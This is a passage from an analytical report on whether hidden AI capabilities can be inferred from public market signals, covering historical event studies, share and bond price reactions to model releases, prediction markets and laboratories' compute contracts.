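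The closing prices therefore pointed to the right company more than four months before the official report. They were a better guide than the next day's *New York Times* headline, which mentioned fears of a leak in the fuel tank, a Martin Marietta product.

Maloney and Mulherin think traders had identified Thiokol within minutes. Their main evidence is that sell orders overwhelmed the market in its shares and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them at 11:52, while the other three companies' shares continued to trade. But Thiokol didn't stand out as quickly in the prices. At 12:36, when its shares resumed trading on another exchange, they were 6.0% below their price before the accident, while Martin Marietta's were down 8.1%. An observer who blamed the company with the biggest fall would have chosen the wrong one. By 1 p.m. Thiokol's fall was the larger, but only by 7.7% to 6.7%.

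Information Transfer Economics' *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) suggests a simpler explanation, that Thiokol's shares fell further because it depended more on NASA. Any delay to the shuttle programme would have hurt it more, whoever was to blame. Maloney and Mulherin had considered this using sales figures from *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Frederick, Blose and colleagues, 1996). NASA provided 18.23% of Thiokol's sales and between 8.53% and 11.86% of the others'. If each company's shares had fallen in proportion to its NASA sales, Thiokol would have lost about 4.5%.

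This answers most of the objection. NASA work could have made up a larger share of Thiokol's profits than of its sales, but that share would have had to be more than twice as large to explain a fall of nearly 12% in the stock price.

Maloney and Mulherin also argue that traders judged the size of the damage well. Thiokol lost about $200 million of market value that day, and its later costs came to roughly the same amount. But that match depends on an assumed profit margin. About $150 million of the costs is the profit Thiokol might have made, at a 10% margin, on a $1.5 billion contract it later decided not to bid for. With a 5% margin on that contract and on the unpaid repair work, the total would be about $112 million.

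It is still unclear how the information reached the market. Some people at NASA and Thiokol had it. NASA had worried about the seals since at least 1982, Thiokol had asked outside engineers for help three months before the accident, and its own engineers had advised against launching that morning. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported trades by Thiokol insiders that day, but junior managers and engineers didn't have to report theirs, so they could have traded without appearing in the records. There was also little money to be made, since everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt together avoided losses of only about $114,000.

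Thiokol's share price showed no sign of the dangerous fault before the accident, even though people inside two organisations knew about it. Maloney and Mulherin checked the days of earlier shuttle launches and found no unusual price movements, trading volume or bets against the company. On the morning of the accident, the shares were slightly up. Outsiders could see signs of the fault in the price only after a public disaster gave investors a reason to ask which contractor was responsible.

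### Coups authorised in secret

In the third case, no public event drew attention to the secrets. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, asked whether share prices reacted when the US and its allies secretly decided to overthrow foreign governments. They studied companies whose property those governments had seized, because the companies would probably get it back if a coup succeeded.

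Dube and colleagues included a coup only if the CIA had attempted to change the regime, the planning documents had been declassified, and the target government had seized property from a listed multinational company. The five cases that qualified were Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. The documents gave 22 dates on which officials secretly approved, funded, carried out or cancelled an operation. The researchers measured the companies' abnormal returns over the four days starting on each date. They expected share prices to fall after cancellations and rise after the other dates.

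Their headline result, a rise of 9.4% with a standard error of 2.7%, is an estimate for a hypothetical company that had lost everything to the foreign government. The actual companies had lost property worth 17.9% of their market value on average, so their shares rose by about 1.6%. An earlier draft, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2008), described its sample as US companies and led with a similar figure of 1.7%.

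Several checks support the result. As expected, the company's shares returned more than usual on 18 of the 22 dates, which would happen by chance less than 0.4% of the time. The effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved the dates forwards or backwards by five to 40 days. It remained when they excluded every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader. Similar companies in the same industries showed no significant effect.

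The effect was large in Congo and Guatemala, smaller in Iran, small and insignificant in Chile, and absent in Cuba. Dube and colleagues suggest that the planned invasion of Cuba was either too widely known to be news or too unlikely to succeed, but they can't tell which. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the result and show how easily a missing signal can be explained away.

Dube and colleagues couldn't identify the traders either, but they describe close ties between officials and the companies. For example, Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the Guatemalan operation, had been on the board of United Fruit, the company with the most to gain from it. Such ties make a leak plausible, but they don't show who leaked the information or who bought the shares.

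For an outsider, it matters more whether anyone could have spotted these movements at the time. The table compares the average effect on three companies with their shares' ordinary four-day movement, calculated from the study's daily figures.

| Company and country | Seized property as a share of market value | Average rise over four days | One standard deviation over four days |
|---|---|---|---|
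| Union Minière, Congo | 33.8% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| United Fruit, Guatemala | 14.8% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Anglo-Iranian Oil, Iran | 31.0% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

None of these rises would pass the usual test of 1.96 standard deviations. Dube and colleagues detected the effect by averaging across 22 dates from declassified documents. An analyst in 1953 didn't have those dates and would have seen only a small weekly rise in an oil company's shares.

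### What made the inferences possible

In the bomb and shuttle cases, the question had only a few possible answers. Suppose four metals are equally likely to be the fuel, and an unusual rise in a producer's shares is three times as likely if its metal is the right one. Seeing such a rise in one company alone increases the probability for its metal from 25% to 50%. With 20 candidates, the same evidence would increase it only from 5% to 14%.

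For the method to work, each possible answer must also have a listed company whose value depends on it. Lithium Corporation was small and specialised in lithium. If the fuel had been plutonium, which the much larger DuPont produced, the search would probably have failed.

The cases differ most in how many other explanations there were for the price moves. *Challenger* is the strongest because the accident happened at a known minute and the share prices of the three other contractors showed how the same news affected companies that weren't to blame. The lithium case is the weakest because rising demand, higher profits and press speculation all pushed the price in the same direction as the secret.

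Finally, somebody has to be able to check the inference. The bomb's fuel, the cause of the accident and the dates of the coup decisions all became public eventually. Had they stayed secret, nobody could have told a correct inference from a coincidence.

Even with these advantages, none of the three cases shows an outsider discovering from a share price that a secret existed. Alchian already knew there was a bomb, investors in 1986 already knew there had been an accident, and Dube and colleagues already had the documents. Someone looking for a hidden AI capability usually has to find out first whether one exists. The *Challenger* case is discouraging here, because Thiokol's share price gave no warning of a fault that its own engineers knew about.

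### Whether we remember only the successes

We probably know about Alchian's memorandum because he was right. If he had picked the beryllium producer, RAND would have had less reason to withdraw the paper, and he would have had no success to recount. If 20 economists had each guessed at random among four metals, about five would have been right, and any of them could later have given a convincing account of how the market revealed the answer.

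RAND's withdrawal of the memorandum may have been better evidence than the share price. If RAND would have let a wrong guess circulate, any colleague who had read the memorandum and heard it was withdrawn could be fairly confident that the fuel was lithium.

The *Challenger* study has a milder version of the same problem. Maloney and Mulherin knew which company was responsible before they looked at the prices, and they chose an accident with an unusually clear answer. They cite earlier research on airline crashes in which share prices also seemed to reflect who was at fault, so the result may not be unique. But we can't estimate how often the method fails from a few well-chosen accidents.

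Dube and colleagues come closest to avoiding the problem, because they chose their coups by a rule and kept Cuba and Chile in the average. Their rule still excludes any operation whose documents remain classified. The secret had a statistically significant effect on share prices in three of the five coups that qualified.

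## Share prices, bond yields and prediction markets around frontier models

Model releases avoid some of the problems with the older cases. There have been dozens, each with a public date, so a researcher can average price movements around all of them instead of choosing a memorable one. A release is also roughly when a capability stops being hidden. If investors usually learn about new capabilities early, prices should tend to move before releases. A large movement afterwards suggests that the news surprised them.

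### Share prices around releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks companies by how exposed their share prices are to AI, then compares the returns of the most and least exposed around the time of 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It does the same for 36 releases by other developers. The table shows by how many percentage points the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed, after adjusting for the market's movement.

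| Trading days included | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Day before release to day after | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Release day and the next day | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Release day and the next five | 1.23 | 0.71 |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves about 0.41 points for the day before a frontier release, more than a third of the three-day gain. Leaks or a launch event that the company had advertised could explain this. Either way, one day's warning is very little when staff may have been using the model for weeks.

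The pattern is hard to see in individual shares. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) mainly studied bonds, but it also followed the S&P 500 and the chip maker Nvidia for 30 trading days on either side of 30 release dates. Apart from brief departures early in that period, neither moved differently than it did around randomly chosen dates. The long window may have hidden a reaction, and the index combines companies that gain from AI with companies that lose.

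### DeepSeek and Nvidia

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) uses the episode to show how long investors can take to understand a release.

R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download and run it. US investors had four full trading days to react before the plunge. They may have needed that time to work out what the model meant for chip spending, or they may have paid attention only once others did. An event study that stopped the day after the release would have missed the fall.

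The direction of a price movement can also be misleading. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, lost value after a laboratory had shown a new capability. An outsider who expected better AI to raise Nvidia's share price would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the fall.

### Software and cybersecurity shares in early 2026

At 1 p.m. New York time on 20 February 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that searches software for security flaws. Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026) reports that cybersecurity shares began falling within minutes. By 24 February, CrowdStrike had lost nearly 17%, Okta 13% and Zscaler 11%.

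Shares in other software companies, Atlassian, Datadog, Intuit and Workday, also fell that week, by between 4.6% and 10%, mostly on the day of the announcement, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*. Intuit sells tax and accounting software, which a security scanner doesn't replace, so investors were probably worried about AI more generally. Stocktwits also notes that Palo Alto Networks had published disappointing results earlier in the week, which explains part of its fall.

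*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measured abnormal returns around three Anthropic announcements, on 27 January, 24 February and 5 March. The clearest reaction came in February, when the sharpest falls were among companies that stood to lose revenue if AI sped up the modernisation of customers' systems. Trading volume was less informative because it rose almost as much in the comparison group (0.70 on the study's logarithmic scale) as among the software service companies (0.73).

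The study calls these results exploratory. Its main window runs from the day before each announcement to the day after, so it can't show whether anyone knew weeks earlier. The window for the February announcement also falls within the sell-off that began on the 20th.

By coincidence, Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview on 24 February too. Selling of CrowdStrike's shares had started four days earlier, after a public announcement, but someone looking back at the chart could easily mistake the February fall for the effect of a leak about Mythos.

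News of Mythos reached investors a month later. Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* says that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 draft items in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store, and that *Fortune* reported on what they revealed. Wallstreetcn's *AI's Next Shock* (2026) reports that cybersecurity shares fell in premarket trading on Friday 27 March, after the exposure became known. By 15:15 GMT, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6% and Tenable 8.3%, according to ShareCompare (2026).

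ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell about 1% that day. Subtracting this leaves abnormal falls of roughly 4% to 7%, and somewhat less for any share that usually moves more than the index. Falls of that size suggest that most of the news had not reached these prices during the month in which Anthropic's staff were using the model. Nor had it reached them from the searchable store, where any investor could in principle have looked.

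Analysts disagreed about whether the shares should have fallen. The bank Berenberg said the abilities under discussion were not new in principle, since Claude could already help developers find flaws in their code. The investment bank Stephens argued that a model like Mythos might increase cyber threats instead of reducing the need for protection. If Stephens is right, the same capability could have raised these companies' share prices.

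### Why advanced AI might raise interest rates

A change in one company's share price may mean only that investors expect it to win business from a competitor. Interest rates on government bonds depend more on what investors expect for the whole economy. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that these rates could show whether investors expected *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

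People save less if they expect to be much richer later, because they will need the money less. They also save less if they expect to be dead. In both cases lenders have less money to offer, and borrowers must pay more for it. The usual formula is

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the growth rate of consumption. People discount the future at rate ρ (rho), which includes their chance of dying, and σ (sigma) measures how much they want to keep their consumption steady over time.

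Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30%, the real rate would be 31%.

Under the formula, a risk of catastrophe also raises the real rate. A 5% chance of human extinction each year would add about five points to ρ, so with growth of 2% the real rate would be about 8%. Growth of 7% with no risk of extinction would also give 8%. An investor therefore couldn't tell from an 8% rate alone whether others expected rapid growth or a high risk of extinction.

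Chow and colleagues then built a model in which the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. They assumed a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036. They also assumed that its arrival would bring a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% annual growth. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years and not especially likely within 30 to 50.

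### Objections to the interest-rate argument

If AI makes only a small group rich, everyone else still has reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that rich people's choices affect prices more, and that an economy could hardly grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

The economist Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which unequal gains lower interest rates instead. In the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), predicted higher rates because each household's share of the automated economy depended on its wealth when the technology arrived. The effect on interest rates depends on who people think will own the gains.

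Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another difficulty, which is that "economic growth" is not really one thing. If growth brings more of the same goods, extra money will matter less to people who already have plenty, but if it brings new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people may want to save for them. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that in some models of this kind, rising growth expectations leave real rates flat or lower them.

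There is also little direct evidence that fear of extinction raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues searched for studies and found essentially none. The closest evidence they found was about individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy increased their life expectancy.

Finally, investors may be wrong. Chow and colleagues think this unlikely because correcting the mistake would be so profitable. They estimate that if real rates should be three percentage points higher, traders could make about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. But a trader who expects AI to kill everyone suddenly, before interest rates have risen, can't profit from betting on the rise. One of their examples of market foresight, Alchian's lithium shares, is also weaker than they suggest.

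### What bond yields did around releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked for evidence in actual bond yields, the annual returns investors get by buying government bonds at current prices. The latest version of their paper, from July 2026, uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. An earlier version, which MIT Sloan summarised, used 15 dates and five laboratories.

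Bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, the result was significant at about the 4% level after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is not significant by the usual standard.

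They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved later. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should instead rise when AI seems to be progressing faster.

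In a simple version of the standard model, the average release would have to reduce either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these reductions add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points. It seems unlikely that three years of rapid AI progress made investors so much more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe some of the model's assumptions as implausible.

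Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in the title of the paper's earlier version. The paper's latest version concludes that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because model releases moved the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. The two readings are compatible if investors expect AI to have large economic effects but not to cause explosive growth.

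### Competing explanations and later tests

Yields may also fall for reasons other than lower growth. For example, if AI enriches people who save most of their income, they may buy more bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy while much government spending doesn't. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would make US debt worth $1.3 trillion more.

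If investors had begun to think the US government safer, the cost of insuring against its default should have changed around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the asset manager PIMCO, offers a partial alternative explanation. It attributes about half of the fall in yields to a lower *term premium*, the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. That half may not reflect any change in the interest rates they expect.

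The most serious challenge comes from Björkegren, who added models from laboratories such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. His sample had 24 closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, and 23 open ones. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

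Björkegren found no meaningful difference in the bond market's response to stronger and weaker models, or to models near the frontier and those further behind it. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he also found none between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. If the size of the advance had driven the bond market, at least one of these comparisons should have shown a difference.

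Changes in interest rates over several years don't provide a clearer signal. Many estimates of the US natural rate of interest, the real rate at which the economy settles in the long run, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Rudebusch (2026) found in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* that news about AI didn't explain the rise. AI could still push rates up without any hidden breakthrough, because companies need so much money for data centres. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion of AI investment over five years.

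### Whether yields moved early

The timing of yield changes is the most interesting part of the bond studies for inferring hidden capability. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Björkegren found some movement in the last seven business days before a release, levelling off afterwards. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that markets react before disclosure. Outsiders sometimes have early access to models. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

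But the releases are too close together to clearly separate "before" from "after". The sample has 16 release dates in 2025, about one every 16 trading days, so the three weeks before one release were often the three weeks after another. Both studies adjust for this statistically, but the adjustment works properly only if every release has a similar effect and overlapping effects add together.

Kung and Paron also report a different pattern for 17 releases. The ten-year yield fell by 0.066 percentage points in a three-day window and by 0.090 over fifteen days, so nearly three-quarters of the fall occurred in the shorter window. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual trading volume in government bonds either, though informed investors' trades might be too small to detect in such a large market.

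Even a real early movement may have occurred because rumours or a laboratory's usual schedule led investors to expect a release, rather than because they knew what the model could do.

### Prediction markets and inside knowledge

Prediction markets let people bet directly on model releases. A typical contract pays $1 if a named event happens by a certain date, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Björkegren cites a contract on the website Polymarket about when OpenAI would release GPT-5. Its price began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the release.

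That kind of movement can reveal that a model exists and is nearly ready to launch, but not how capable it is. Other contracts are bets on which company will have the best model at the end of a month. They often rely on a public leaderboard such as Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. A hidden model affects the price of these contracts only if traders expect it to be on the leaderboard in time, so a laboratory could have by far the best model and still be a poor bet for that month.

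Laboratory staff have the knowledge and opportunity to trade on prediction markets. OpenAI fired an employee who it said had "used confidential OpenAI information" in connection with these markets, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI said its policies forbid this but did not name the employee or describe the trades.

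The dismissal may not have been an isolated case. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket* quotes *Wired*'s finding that Unusual Whales, a company that tracks market activity, had flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events. Ground News describes one cluster of 13 new accounts that bet a total of $309,486, an average of about $24,000 each, in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser.

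These are only suspicions. If new accounts regularly place large bets on launches that don't happen, a similar cluster of bets before the next launch date means little.

Prediction markets once welcomed people with inside information because their bets made prices more accurate, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, but attitudes have since become stricter. The exchange Kalshi accused a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast of insider trading after he traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success. His employer fired him, according to *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* (Pollard, 2026). If exchanges and laboratories succeed in stopping such trades, prediction market prices will reflect less of what staff know, just as share prices do under insider-trading law.

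### From a price to a capability

All these prices combine how likely investors think something is with how much they think it would matter. Suppose a cybersecurity company's shares fall by 5% after a rumour about a new model. Investors may think there is a 10% chance that the model will destroy half the company's value, or a 50% chance that it will destroy a tenth. Both beliefs would explain the fall, but the first would suggest a revolutionary model that probably doesn't exist, and the second a moderately useful one that may well exist.

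To infer a capability from a share price, an outsider needs a separate estimate of how that capability would affect the company's profits. The effect depends on the laboratory's plans for the model and on whether customers will still want the older product. Inferring capability from interest rates requires even more assumptions, about how AI affects growth, who receives the gains, and how much those people save.

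Comparing several companies' share prices can narrow the possible explanations for a move. On the day of the Mythos news, Tenable, which specialises in finding weaknesses in customers' systems, fell further than CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks or Zscaler, as we would expect if investors were worried about an AI that finds security flaws. A similar pattern with no news to explain it would be a reason to suspect a hidden model with that ability, although one day's difference between four volatile shares could easily be chance.

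## Capital spending and compute contracts

Spending on compute is more directly tied to a laboratory's activity than share prices or bond yields are. Even if a private laboratory publishes nothing about its purchases, an outsider can use its suppliers' figures to estimate how much computation it could perform, and when.

### From dollars to calculations

The estimate has two steps:

number of chips = yearly spending × share that pays for chips ÷ yearly cost of one chip

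total calculation = number of chips × top speed of a chip × utilisation × time

Only part of the money pays for chips. The rest goes to buildings, power, networking and the supplier's profit. *Utilisation*, the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, is well below 100%, partly because chips sit idle while data moves between them.

SpaceX, the rocket company, which also owns an AI business, disclosed a contract with Anthropic in its May 2026 prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for capacity in two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II.

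| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Share that pays for chips | 30% | 60% |
| Yearly cost of one chip | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Number of chips | 300,000 | 1.2 million |
| Top speed, in operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 25% | 45% |
| Operations in a year | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |

The $15 billion is a published figure, and the other inputs are round assumptions. A yearly cost of $15,000 would fit a $45,000 chip replaced after three years, and $7,500 would fit a $30,000 chip replaced after four. The top speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100.

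The high result is about seven times the low one, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of two. Even the low result is over 200 times the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But each result covers everything the chips do in a year, including answering customers, so a single training run would use only part of that computation.

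A reported chip count narrows the range. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the deal, it said the first Colossus site had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI). That is about 1.36 kilowatts per GPU, close to the 1.3 kilowatts implied by the earlier figure for H100s, so the two reported figures are consistent.

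Anthropic's payment also covers some of Colossus II, so 220,000 GPUs is a minimum. The low estimate implies about 80,000 more GPUs there, which is plausible. The high estimate implies almost a million more, drawing about 1,300 megawatts. If power permits or satellite images showed that Colossus II supplied much less power than that, an outsider could reject the high estimate.

The price per chip may also be unusually high. If the first site provided all the capacity, Anthropic would pay about $68,000 a year per GPU, compared with $50,000 in the low estimate and $12,500 in the high one. When chips are scarce, the same money buys fewer of them, so an outsider who assumes normal prices will overestimate the laboratory's compute.

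Published costs per megawatt can mislead even more. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, a figure SpaceX later deleted. At that price, 300 megawatts would cost $810 million, or about $3,700 for each of 220,000 GPUs. The GPUs alone cost far more than that, so the figure presumably excludes them. Someone who missed this would conclude that $15 billion could build over 5,500 megawatts, enough for four million GPUs.

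### Why capex guidance says little about one laboratory

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each publish capex guidance, a forecast of their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and update it with their quarterly results. A sharp increase in a company's forecast doesn't necessarily mean that its researchers have found something worth spending on.

But the forecast covers equipment with many uses. A data centre can train models, run them for customers or host another company's software. Some of this equipment serves the company's competitors. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Spread evenly over the contract, which ends in July 2033, that is about $16.5 billion a year. Alphabet may therefore raise its forecast because of Anthropic's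 orders rather than a discovery at Google DeepMind.

A company may also raise its spending because a competitor did. If Microsoft announces a large increase, Amazon has a reason to build more to avoid losing cloud customers, even if its own research is going badly. Four rising forecasts may therefore reflect one company's decision and three responses to it. Forecasts can also rise because chips or building materials cost more, in which case the extra money buys no extra compute.

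Compute is also ordered too early for the orders to be a response to what the finished model can do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. On that schedule, capacity that arrived in February 2026, when Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, would have been ordered between August 2024 and February 2025.

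A secret breakthrough would be hard to detect even if it changed a company's spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company forecasts capex of $195 billion to $205 billion and a breakthrough leads it to spend $2 billion more. The increase would fit inside the range, so the company wouldn't have to change its forecast.

### Reading a contract through the other party's filings

Contracts are more useful because they connect a named laboratory to a particular amount of compute. Companies other than the laboratory can also disclose them. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, though Anthropic had not yet published one of its own. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings, but a few came from suppliers.

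SpaceX's disclosure was the most informative. Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would use all of the first Colossus site. Two weeks later, SpaceX's prospectus gave the price, an end date of May 2029 and a right for either side to end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. SEC staff then asked SpaceX how it had considered whether to file the agreement itself, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

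The companies had signed further agreements and amendments since May, and by October the figures were out of date. Anthropic's own prospectus put its spending with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion. Hindustan Times (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. An outsider relying on SpaceX's prospectus would have been right about the original deal but would have expected less than half that monthly payment.

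In its third-quarter accounts, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that this was Anthropic. If Anthropic had paid the original $1.25 billion a month throughout the quarter, SpaceX's total revenue would have been about $10.9 billion. A higher total would suggest that Anthropic had already begun paying for extra capacity. Outsiders can do this calculation without seeing the amended contract, but only if they have identified the customer correctly.

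Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, disclosed in an SEC filing that it had guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to "a customer". Its press release for the same financing, issued with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, named the customer as Anthropic. A reader with both documents could identify the laboratory and the size of the guarantee.

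Cape Fear Advisors found that TeraWulf, a data centre company, disclosed in its July filing a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Hawesville, Kentucky, with delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. At the first Colossus site's power use per GPU, that would supply about 295,000 GPUs. Newer chips may each need more power but do more calculation with it, so megawatts are a better guide to the site's size than any chip count.

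The largest contracts were often the hardest to find. Google included its sales to Anthropic in a backlog of several hundred billion dollars without naming the customer, and Amazon mentioned only an "amended commercial arrangement". A deal that would transform a small supplier may be too small a part of Google's business to require separate disclosure, so the largest compute suppliers may reveal the least about their customers. But small suppliers aren't always more open. CoreWeave, a cloud company, issued a press release announcing an agreement with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings.

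### Take-or-pay terms, exit rights and delivery dates

A contract's headline value doesn't show how much the buyer must pay. Under a *take-or-pay commitment*, the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Other contracts state a maximum, or let either party leave. The table gives the terms of Anthropic's largest contracts as Tom's Hardware lists them, with Rijo's later figure for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
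|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more from 2027 | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix it |
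| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a serious unfixed breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |

Take-or-pay terms make an order better evidence of what the buyer expects, because the buyer has to pay even if its expectations are wrong. An order that the buyer can cancel cheaply may be only a precaution. Under the original SpaceX terms, for example, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion for three months' notice at the full rate, about 8% of the $45 billion headline value.

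SpaceX can also end the contract on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can't be sure of keeping those chips for a research programme that lasts years. Anthropic can rely more on Google or Amazon, so an outsider guessing where it would run a long training effort should give more weight to its contracts with them.

A contract provides compute only once the capacity is delivered. Nscale, for instance, bills Anthropic only after Anthropic has accepted the delivered capacity, and the chip maker AMD will not supply its first hardware until 2027. An outsider therefore needs the delivery date as well as the signing date, and has to allow for delays in obtaining chips, permits or grid connections.

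Some suppliers also take on part of the buyer's risk. On 26 October, banks and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a report in *Fortune*. The analyst Gil Luria thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also supports the financing of some large customers. Broadcom probably knows more about Anthropic's plans than the public does, but if Luria is right, its guarantee isn't necessarily a sign of confidence in something hidden.

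### Why the published totals differ

In the autumn of 2026, news reports put Anthropic's compute commitments at about $450 billion, $518 billion, over $600 billion and about $800 billion. Most of the differences come from what each total includes.

The $450 billion covers cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s breakdown of a draft prospectus: $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31 billion for Microsoft and up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda. These add up to $338 billion, and the newspaper said there were other deals. Adding SpaceX's $120.5 billion gives about $459 billion, so SpaceX probably accounts for most of the remainder.

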